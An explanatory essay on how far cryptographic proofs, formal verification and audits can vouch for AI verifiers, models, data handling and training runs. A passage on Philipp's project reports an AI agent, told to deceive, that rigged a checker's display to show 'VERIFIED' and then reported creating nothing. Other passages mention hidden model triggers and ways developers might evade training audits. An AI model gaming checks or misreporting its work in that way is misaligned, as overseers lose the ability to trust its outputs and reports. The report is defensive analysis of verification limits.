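A verifier with perfect code still depends on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved. Many proof systems rely on an elliptic curve called BN254. IETF's *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, notes that many software libraries adopted the curve for 128-bit security, but that it now provides no more than 100 bits. Each bit doubles the work an attacker must do, so an attack now takes at least 268 million times less work than it would at 128 bits. It would still take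 about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far too many to be practical.

On 6 December 2026 researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that the curve "should now be treated as insecure". White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time and that nobody can change its contracts to use another curve. Justin Drake, one of the foundation's researchers, thought there was a "material chance" that somebody could take the money with a single forged proof.

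The foundation did not explain the weakness or say how much an attack would cost. This may have been sensible, but users of a supposedly trustless system had to trust a few experts when deciding whether to move their money.

The Fiat–Shamir transform depends on a different assumption, that the hash function's output is as good as random. Cryptographers had already designed proof systems specifically to be sound under this assumption but unsound with any real hash function. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard system that people had used in practice.

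The system is based on the GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2008. GKR starts with a program's claimed output and works back to the input, using the sum-check protocol at each step. In a simplified version, the program outputs two numbers, u and v, and the protocol represents them as a straight line with value u at 0 and v at 1. The verifier checks the line at a random point r. If the prover falsely claims that both outputs are 0, the claimed line is 0 everywhere. The true line agrees with it at most at one point, which a random r would almost certainly miss.

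But when r comes from a hash, a program can calculate r itself, because the hash function is public and the program has the input that the prover committed to. If the program finds that r will be 5, it can output u = 5 and v = 4, which lie on the line 5 − r. That line is 0 at r = 5, so the false claim passes this check, and every later check tests a true claim.

Changing the hash function does not help, because an attacker can build a program that contains the new one. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to disguise the attack. For any program and any output, an attacker can build a second program that behaves identically on every input, then produce a valid proof that the second program gave the chosen output. Testing the second program, or even proving that its outputs were always correct, would not reveal the attack, which is visible only in the program's internal workings.

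The attack therefore mainly threatens systems that let the prover write the program. If a regulator publishes the program, or if everyone uses a standard model architecture with no hash function in it, a provider cannot build the attack into the program. The attack also does not affect proofs in which a live verifier picks random challenges, and it does not show that every use of the Fiat–Shamir transform is unsafe. Khovratovich and colleagues also found versions in which the attacker writes the program without knowing which hash function the system will use, but these need either an impractically long chain of calculations or further assumptions.

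Designers can respond by using a hash function that takes more consecutive steps than the programs they accept, so that no accepted program can calculate its own challenges. This blocks the known attack, but it makes hashing slower or limits which programs can be accepted. It does not prove the system secure, so users still have to rely on cryptographers' judgement that no better attack exists.

### Compilers with hidden instructions

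The flaws described so far were mistakes or wrong assumptions, but a saboteur could plant one that is harder to detect. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

A compiler translates a program's source code into the machine code that a computer runs. A saboteur could change a compiler so that it recognises the source code of a verifier and adds an instruction to accept any proof that ends in a particular secret number. The change would not appear in the verifier's source code, but anyone who examined the compiler's source code would see it.

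Thompson's second step removes that evidence. Developers normally use the existing version of a compiler to build the next one, so the saboteur adds another trick, which recognises the compiler's source code and inserts both tricks into the new compiler. After building this compiler once, the saboteur can delete the tricks from the source. Every later version will still contain them, even though its source code is clean.

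Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." If he was right, publishing a verifier's source code would protect careful readers less than it seems to.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a reply in a 2009 thesis. It needs a second compiler that comes from somewhere else. Let A be the suspect compiler, in machine code, and let T be the independent one:

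1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result, B, will probably contain different machine code from A, because T translates in its own way. But if T is honest, B does whatever A's source code says it should.
2. Use B to compile the same source code again, producing C.
3. Compare C with A.

Wheeler's method tests a compiler, A, by compiling its source code with a second compiler, T, to produce B, and then compiling the same source with B to produce C. If A is a faithful translation of its source and was built with itself, A and B behave the same way. They must then produce the same machine code from the same source, so C will match A exactly. If A contains the hidden code Thompson described and T does not insert it, C will be clean and will differ from A. Wheeler used this method on several compilers, including a version of GCC, one of the most widely used.

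T can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as it has no backdoor that affects this particular source code in the same way. That is much easier to believe if unconnected people wrote T. Both compilers must also produce the same output on every run, since anything that varies, such as a date stamp, would spoil the comparison. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to read the source for ordinary mistakes. If both compilers run on the same sabotaged chip, the comparison could be worthless.

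Thompson showed that reading source code is not enough, but Wheeler's test makes the attack much harder to hide. Anyone with the source code and a second compiler can repeat the test, though most users will depend on somebody else who has done so.

### Adding up the chances of failure

Proof systems often come with impressively small error probabilities, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To see how much these matter, call the chance of a serious failure at each layer p₁, p₂ and so on. A false claim can pass only if at least one layer fails, so

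P(a false claim passes) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The chance that at least one of several failures happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are related.

The following figures are invented, and probably generous to the people who write the software.

| Source of failure | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| An unlucky random challenge | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| A false mathematical assumption | 1 in 10,000 |
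| A bad setup or installation | 1 in 5,000 |
| A missing or wrong equation | 1 in 1,000 |
| A faulty or sabotaged compiler | 1 in 50,000 |
| A mistake in the verifier's code | 1 in 2,500 |

The total is 0.00172, or about 1 in 580. Lowering the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ term to 2⁻¹²⁸ would reduce the total by less than one part in 10²⁷. Halving the chance of a wrong equation would reduce it to about 1 in 820.

The numbers in the table also measure different things. The chance of an unlucky challenge applies to each attempt at cheating, and repeated challenges reduce it, as in twenty rounds of Freivalds' test. The 1 in 1,000 for a missing equation reflects people's uncertainty about whether the verifier has that flaw at all. If it does, a forger who knows about the flaw can succeed every time, and running the same verifier twenty times would give the same wrong answer each time.

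Premise 4 is therefore false for any verifier that people are likely to use. Customers who rely on a green tick are trusting the people who wrote the equations and the code much more than they are trusting mathematics. They can reduce this risk, as the shopper did with her second scale, by arranging checks so that an error gets through only if several of those people fail at once.

Suppose two teams write separate verifiers for the same proof system, and a customer accepts a proof only if both verifiers do. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the chance that both verifiers contain a serious mistake is 1 in 6.25 million, compared with 1 in 2,500 for a single verifier. But the total chance of failure falls only from 1 in 580 to about 1 in 760, because both verifiers use the same equations. Requiring proofs from two entirely separate systems, with their own equations, compilers and assumptions,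 would reduce the risk much more. If each system has a 1 in 580 chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about 3 in a million.

Some blockchain projects are trying a second proof system or protected hardware as a backup, according to Chaliasos and colleagues. This costs more, and when the two results disagree, the whole system may have to stop until someone works out which is wrong. The failures also may not be independent. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* describes programmers who made the same mistake while working on different systems.

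## Whether formal proof can vouch for the verifier

A second verifier helps little if its programmers made the same mistakes as the first team. Developers could instead try to prove that a verifier's code is correct, which could rule out the missing equations and forgotten checks that auditors keep finding.

But someone has to check the proof. Proofs about programs are long and tedious, so developers usually have another program check them, and that program may have bugs too. A third program could check the second, but the same doubt would apply to the third and to any after it. Philosophers call this a regress. If it has no end, better engineering can never make premise 4 of the replacement thesis true.

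### A small program that checks every step

Proof assistants such as Lean address the regress by keeping the last program, called the kernel, down to several thousand lines. Someone states the theorem in a formal language, and anyone may supply the proof. The kernel then checks every step against a fixed set of rules.

In Lean, every expression has a type, and a proof is an expression whose type is the claim it proves. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If h is such a function and p is a proof of P, then h(p) is a proof of Q, and the kernel only has to confirm that p has the type that h requires. If p proved some other claim, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the step.

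The programs that search for proofs can have many bugs without making a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks everything they produce. So it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or how carefully. The reader only has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem.

Axioms are claims that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and an author can add more. A dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom, but a reader can have Lean list the axioms that any theorem depends on.

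The wording of a formal statement is harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

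### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a computer-checked "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. Mathematicians believe that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof that this is false, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language.

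The proof was invalid, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but the version Kumar used lacked a different check, which let an expression in the false proof through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof.

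Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that one proof exploited both bugs, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the public report about nanoda. Multiplying the failure rates of two checkers assumes that they fail independently. That may be true of honest mistakes in separate programs, but an attacker who reads bug reports can look for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He also thinks that Lean's kernel contains too much. It has built-in rules for complicated definitions. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, which he helped create, build up such definitions from simpler principles outside the kernel.

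De Moura, who created Lean, reported two days later that an AI search had found more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. That answers Paulson's first point fairly well, though these bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from someone trying to pass off a false proof as real. Paulson's second point remains persuasive, and Lean's developers are now trying to simplify the kernel.

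They have also begun to prove kernels correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche accepts only proofs that are consistent with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Con-leche is fast enough for everyday use and can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

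Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which looks circular. But a bug in that kernel would undermine the proof only if the proof happened to depend on it, and most bugs of this kind affect very unusual expressions. Other kernels can also check the proof. The assumption about set theory is harder to remove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system of this sort can prove its own consistency. Such a proof would not be evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

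Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that turned it into machine code had a bug. To guard against this, Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two programs go through different compilers, so a compiler bug would probably affect only one of them.

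### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Mathematicians soon had an important use for these kernels. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-known exceptions, have real part 1/2. These zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code.

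The code was about 17 million lines long. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line and worked 40 hours a week would need more than 22 years to read it. Yet by the next day Lean's users had certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
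2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the exported proof. The export contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with the checking.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks of the proof. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results needed. Rubinstein ran these checks on an Anthropic proof using Claude Code, which is also an Anthropic product. He published his scripts so that others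 could repeat the checks, and several people have run similar ones.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which someone could read in five or six weeks at the same pace. It proves the same theorems, and all six kernels that Rubinstein tried accepted it.

People can know that the theorem is true without understanding why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from three AI systems. On 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen claims it did not prove outright.

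### What a reader must still inspect

In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis reads roughly as follows:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second condition excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but must have a value in Lean.

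Suppose someone had typed "complex number n" instead of "natural number n". Every s equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n, namely n = −s/2 − 1, so the condition would exclude all the zeros. The theorem would then be vacuously true, and every kernel would accept a proof a few lines long.

Leaving the condition out altogether would be less dangerous, because nobody could prove the resulting statement. It would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2. A finished proof is therefore good evidence that a statement doesn't claim too much, but it is no evidence that the statement claims enough.

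A reader who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can skip the 17 million lines, but somebody has to inspect the following:

- the statement, and the definitions it uses, such as that of the zeta function;
- the comparison between that statement and the theorem in the proof;
- the list of axioms;
- the kernels, which should be current versions, and the rules they apply;
- the computers that ran the checks and displayed the results.

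Lean's display can mislead people even when its kernel is sound. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows blue tick marks beside a nonsensical short proof. The bug was in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel's logic, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is trustworthy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported it more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so he could not have chosen the wording to suit his argument. The release also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family, but uses its own wording for those statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that two of them depend on a strict inequality. With ≤ in place of <, they would be false, because they would also cover zeros whose real part is not 1/2.

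Other statements are much longer. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, according to Xena. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. Readers also have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

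### From a theorem to a running program

A theorem about a verifier for AI answers takes many definitions to state, like the classification of finite simple groups. To state FlashProve's soundness formally, someone has to define the commitment, every layer of the model and how the model rounds numbers. If the definition rounded 2.5 up and the model that customers use rounded it down, the theorem would be about a slightly different model.

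FlashProve comes with two verifiers, one that its developers proved correct in Lean and a faster one in C++. The developers do not promise that FlashProve's paper, the Lean model and the running code agree. A customer who uses the C++ verifier therefore benefits from the Lean proof only as far as the two verifiers behave alike. Running both would be sensible when an answer is important.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine how Lean code can differ from the paper it translates. An AI translating a written argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may quietly replace a faulty step with a different one that works. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that the Lean proof does not match the written one. They also show that no program could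 translate all mathematical writing faithfully, because its ambiguities are too hard to resolve. People can still compare one paper with its code, and a mismatch doesn't make the Lean theorem false. But an engineer who builds a new verifier from FlashProve's paper can't assume that the Lean proof covers what they build.

The gap between the Lean model and the running program is easier to close. One way, as in Breitner's work on con-ron, is to prove that the fast program follows the same method as the one already proved correct. Another is to prove properties of the machine code directly, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude did this for security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such work used to take experts years,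 which gave developers a good excuse for leaving the gap open. That excuse is now weaker, though proving that a library has certain security properties establishes less than proving that a verifier is sound.

### Checkers that no person reviewed

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents write verified checkers from start to finish. The checkers are for solvers, programs that decide whether a set of conditions can all be true together. When a solver finds that they can, it gives an example that anyone can check, but when it finds that they can't, the user has nothing to check. This is a problem if the conditions describe an attack and the user wants to know that none is possible.

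A certificate solves this by recording the solver's reasoning. For example, the conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y" can't all hold. If x is false, the first condition makes y true, and then the second fails. If x is true, the third condition makes y true, and then the fourth fails. A checker can follow these steps without searching for them.

The agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 44,700 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,200 lines of Rust. Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code or the proofs. For most kinds of certificate, the agents produced two checkers, each with a proof that it accepts only correct answers.

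The checkers rejected every forged certificate in a series of attacks and exposed errors in established tools. One popular checker, drat-trim, reads numbers that begin with 0 in base eight, so it takes −010 to mean −8. It therefore finds a contradiction between "x₈ is true" and "x₁₀ is false" when the second condition is written as −010.

The specifications caused more trouble. One failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' own software reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, an agent found a specially written symbol that two programs read differently, which allowed a false proof to pass as certified. Published standards contained mistakes too. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for many solvers, one definition has a misplaced bracket. Another, taken literally, gives different results from the leading solver z3 on 12,867 inputs.

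A specification can also be correct but leave something out. Philipp's specification requires that a checker never accept a false answer, so a checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider would still satisfy it. The reviewing agents might all miss such a gap because nearly all of them were the same model. Philipp writes that zero trust still requires trust, but in different places.

Most of this evidence comes from one project, and Philipp tested part of the system only on his own example programs and on the checkers themselves. The failed reviews are still informative because they happened in a project whose main purpose was to avoid trusting anything unchecked.

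### Whether a proof needs readers

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal proofs about programs could not give people the confidence that mathematical proofs do. They said that a proof convinces mathematicians because colleagues read it, explain it to one another and use it in their own work, exposing errors along the way. They argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, and imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED".

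The Riemann hypothesis is a strong counterexample. Alpöge's proof was about 850 times as long as the imagined one, yet experts had full confidence in it within a day without reading it, because a kernel had checked every step, which most human readers don't do.

De Millo and his colleagues were right that people would have to be involved, but they did not have to read the proof. Experts examined the statement, volunteers compiled the code on their own machines, and programmers had spent months attacking and repairing the kernels. This happened quickly because the Riemann hypothesis is so famous. A new release of a verifier is unlikely to attract dozens of volunteers competing to test it.

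They also doubted that anyone could write a short, clear specification for most real software. Philipp's failed reviews support that doubt. People can benefit from a proof without understanding it, and a customer of an AI company may not care why FlashProve is sound. But someone has to understand the theorem, and that gets harder as the definitions get longer.

### Whether a proof can cover a machine

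The American philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine that follows certain rules. People can learn only from experience whether a physical computer follows those rules, so a proof never guarantees what a real machine will do.

Fetzer was right, and people who verify software generally accept his point. Philipp, for example, excludes attacks on hardware and the operating system. How much Fetzer's point matters depends on how people run the check. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof on their own machines, and the same hardware fault is very unlikely to have affected every machine, so hardware faults are no longer a serious reason to doubt the result.

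A customer with one laptop is in a weaker position. One of the agents in Philipp's project, which he had told to deceive the system, changed the function that prints a checker's verdict. When a certain setting was on, the function printed "VERIFIED" even though the checker had rejected a bad proof. The altered program passed formal verification because the formal proof did not cover what appeared on the screen. The agent then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp fixed the problem by preventing agents from changing that part of the code, but malicious software on a customer's laptop could just as easily display a false green tick.

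### How far the regress shrinks

Formal proof does not end the regress, because people must still trust the kernel, the axioms, the wording of the statement and the machine. But it leaves them with much less to trust. For the Riemann hypothesis, instead of 17 million lines, they have to trust a short statement, the definitions behind it and a few small programs that many others have tried to break. After half a dozen kernels have accepted the proof, a seventh would hardly change anyone's mind, so it is reasonable to stop there.

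The gain for a verifier of AI answers is smaller. In the invented figures used earlier for a single verifier, the total chance of a serious failure was about 0.0017, or 1 in 580, and wrong equations and mistakes in the verifier's code contributed 0.0014 to that total. If a formal proof covered both, but the theorem was worded in a way that missed one such flaw in ten, their contribution would fall to 0.00014 and the total to about 1 in 2,200. A perfectly worded theorem would lower the total only to about 1 in 3,100, because the mathematical assumptions, the compiler and the installation could still fail.

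More proofs could reduce how much depends on the compiler, but they can't settle whether the specification is worded correctly. A proof assistant can show that one formal statement follows from another, but not that either means what a customer thinks it means. If someone writes a second specification to check the first, someone has to judge the second one too. This continues until people decide they have read carefully enough, and most customers will have to leave that decision to others.

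## What proofs leave out about developers and their models

Even if the theorem captures exactly what people want to prove and the verifier has no flaws, a proof covers only the computation that someone submitted and the data that someone supplied. Suppose a clinic pays for a hosted model to summarise patients' records, and every summary arrives with a valid proof that the advertised model wrote it. The clinic no longer has to trust the company about which model wrote the summaries, but it still has to trust the company about a good deal else.

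### Runs that nobody submits

A proof that one training run took place is no evidence about other runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose the clinic's supplier proves that it trained its model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. It could also have trained a second model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations in another data centre, and the proof about the first would still be valid.

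The clinic would notice if a summary came without a proof, because it has the summary. People outside the company have nothing from a secret training run, so they don't know that a proof is missing. Examining the products a company sells does not help much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that this would not reveal large private uses of AI, such as cyberattacks or disinformation.

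### Valid proofs about mislabelled data

A commitment fixes data, but it doesn't show where the data came from or whether it is true. Suppose the company tests its model on 10,000 records that doctors have labelled with a diagnosis, and 300 of the labels are wrong. The company could give a valid proof of a 97 per cent score for a model that always gave the right diagnosis, and of a 100 per cent score for a model that matched every label, including the wrong ones.

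The company might also promise that it trained the model only on licensed textbooks. It could commit to a set of files labeled "licensed textbooks" and prove that it trained on them, even if some were stolen patient records. If hospitals and publishers digitally signed their files when they created them, a proof could show that every training file carried an approved signature. The clinic would then have to trust the signers instead of the company, which is an improvement if the signers have no stake in the model.

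### Whether anyone kept a copy

The clinic also wants to know that nobody has kept its patients' records. Many providers promise zero data retention, which *Zero Data Retention*, from the AI model routing service OpenRouter, defines as not storing a customer's data "for any period of time". Like other negative claims, this is hard to prove. A provider could prove that it ran a program to delete a file, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so no proof about one copy can rule out another.

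In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported that several providers had failed to keep customers' data private. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos's researchers planted traps in about two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake key to an empty Amazon cloud account, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). If anyone used the key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

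At least three providers had leaked prompts, and all three learned of it from the researchers. According to the Chinese version of OpenRouter's report, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), thieves at one provider took everything the researchers had sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. In the other two cases, the stolen prompts included some that the researchers had marked for zero retention. The English version, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), reports that OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of the endpoints through which it reaches models, some only as a precaution.

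Some failures involved no theft. The Chinese AI company MiniMax admitted that its own security system had saved web addresses from customers' prompts and opened some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. It said it had found no sign that anything else in the prompts it checked had reached outsiders. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) also reports that Notion, which makes note-taking software, discovered that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract not to. A provider can break this kind of promise by accident, so customers need it to be competent as well as honest.

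Traps like these can reveal a leak but can't show that there was none. If a thief stole 500 of the planted prompts and tried one key in every thousand, the researchers would have about a 61 per cent chance of noticing nothing. A provider that stored every prompt but never opened the files would not set off any traps.

Promises of zero data retention also have exceptions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it is legally required to report. OpenRouter's zero-retention setting does not cover tools such as web search, which other companies may run.

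### Software that cannot keep a copy

Nobody can search every disk a provider might own for copies of a prompt. But a customer can encrypt the prompt so that only one program can read it, and someone can prove that this program never leaks it. The claim to prove is then about every possible run of one program instead of every copy in the world, and formal proof is well suited to claims of that kind.

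A customer can use hardware attestation to find out which program holds the decryption key, but that program may still handle the prompt insecurely. It could return the correct answer and also write the prompt to an ordinary log. In November 2026 the cloud company Phala disclosed that an attacker had been able to read customers' requests even though Phala's protected hardware worked as designed. Kang and his colleagues audited six AI services of this type and found nine recurring kinds of failure.

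Their project, Confine, tries to supply the missing proofs in two ways. Bastion takes an existing program that runs the language model Llama 2 and proves that the compiled program can't create, change or delete any file, and can write output only to one private channel. Verity is a new service built around a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a proof that each successful reply depends only on the approved model and the current request, and goes back through the encrypted channel of the customer who made the request.

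Verity's first property is needed because a model stores intermediate values in memory while it writes. If the service reused that memory without clearing it, one patient's record could affect a reply to a different clinic, even if the program read only memory it was allowed to read.

The proofs depend on the protected hardware working and on the clinic's software checking which program it is connected to before sending anything. The clinic must also encrypt the record before any intermediary sees it. Dragos found that requests often pass through several companies, each of which can read the whole prompt. These results are also early, and Qwen3-0.6B has less than one six-hundredth as many parameters as Llama 4 Maverick.

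### Promises, motives and silence

Some of the clinic's questions are about the company's future conduct rather than a computation, such as whether it would tell customers if it discovered that its model often misreads children's doses. The company could sign a promise to tell them, and the signature would prove that it made the promise, but whether it keeps the promise depends on decisions it hasn't made yet. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers and rushed out products.

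Companies also change their rules. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used its most advanced models, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping the data. Anthropic later said it would soften its rule. Each side had serious reasons. A company that keeps no records, for example, may find it harder to notice an attack spread over many requests. Even a perfect proof about July's requests would not have shown a customer what the rule would be in September.

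Knowing a developer's motives helps people predict such decisions. Two companies might run the same safety test and publish identical proofs, one because it worries about hurting people and the other because a regulator insists. If the regulator stopped insisting, the second company would probably stop testing. A customer who saw only the proofs couldn't tell the two companies apart.

Proofs also reveal little about what a company leaves out. They can show that everything in a safety report is true, but not that the report includes the most worrying result.

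### A faithful run of an unreliable model

The clinic also has to decide whether to trust the model, which is a separate question from whether to trust the company. Suppose a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, but the model writes in its summary that she has no allergies. The proof is still valid, because the advertised model did write that summary. This can happen even when the company is honest, and a dishonest company could supply an excellent model while keeping copies of its customers' data.

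A proof also doesn't rule out harmful behaviour learned in training. If the model had learned to agree with whatever a doctor seemed to believe, or had a hidden response to a secret phrase, a proof would still confirm that the model had run faithfully, even when that behaviour caused harm.

The proof still helps the clinic investigate, because it rules out a swapped model and a tampered reply. The clinic can then look for the cause in the record, the instructions or the model itself. It also knows that any earlier tests of the committed model apply to the model it is using. But the clinic has no reason to rely on the next summary without those tests or its own experience of checking summaries against records.

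### Proofs of training

The first two gaps would be smaller if developers could prove how they trained their models. At each training step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. A proof of training shows that each new set of weights follows from the previous set and the committed data.

Small systems of this kind exist, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviews them. One of them, VeriLoRA, covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes about 250 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take about 29 days on one chip. According to an earlier estimate, proofs would multiply the compute needed for full frontier training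 by about 500,000.

A method that takes less computation is to rerun parts of the training on a computer that the auditor trusts and compare the results. A dishonest developer may be able to invent a record that passes this test without having done the training, so Baker and colleagues propose adding checks to catch such records.

### Watching a frontier training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to combine random checks with an independent record of what the machines did:

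1. The developer commits to the training data, the starting weights and a secret specification that describes every operation in a training step.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves that it carried out one complete step on them.
3. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate values at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain.
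4. Devices called network taps hash the data that pass between machines. Without them, the developer could publish a consistent record of a run that never happened.
5. After the record is final, the auditor reveals a random number that it committed to before training. The number determines which steps to check. The developer reruns those steps and proves that they match the record.

The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips perform, so the developer doesn't need an integer version of the model. But the chips must produce identical results whenever they repeat a step. Meeting this requirement slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in a test on a seven-billion-parameter model. The researchers estimate that the method would add a total of $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. They think a working prototype would take about three years.

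Like other spot checks, these catch widespread cheating but can miss a single false step. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps in a run of 100,000, the chance of missing every false step is about 1 in 23,000 when 1 per cent of the steps are false, and 99 per cent when only one step is false. Complete proofs of 1,000 steps would cost about $14 million. The researchers' suggested budget of $326,000 covers complete proofs of only ten steps, along with thousands of checks on small parts of others.

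Rules about the amount of training are easier to enforce. If a developer uses twice as much data as it declared, about half of its training steps will use examples it never committed to. Each random check of a step's input then has about an even chance of exposing the developer, and the chance that seven checks all miss is about 1 in 128. The auditor can catch a developer that runs extra steps by comparing the number of exchanges recorded by the taps with the number of declared steps.

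Much of the system does not exist yet. Nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of a training step, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, for a language model with even a million parameters. The researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if this turned out to be impossible. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, or models like Maverick that send each token to a few experts.

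The taps record only the machines they are attached to, so the scheme assumes that the developer has no others. This assumption matters more because the protocol does not yet establish where the starting weights came from. A developer could do most of its training on hidden machines, bring the resulting weights to the monitored data centre as its "starting weights", and then give a valid proof of a short run there.

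### Checking an international agreement

Baker and colleagues deal with hidden machines directly. They ask how one state could check that another was following rules about AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector would have to establish four things:

- the declared uses of the chips are accurate;
- those uses follow the rules;
- declared data centres have no large undeclared uses;
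- no large data centres are hidden.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever part was easiest to evade. If inspectors had a 99 per cent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole system would be only about 30 per cent effective, and better proofs about declared runs would not change that.

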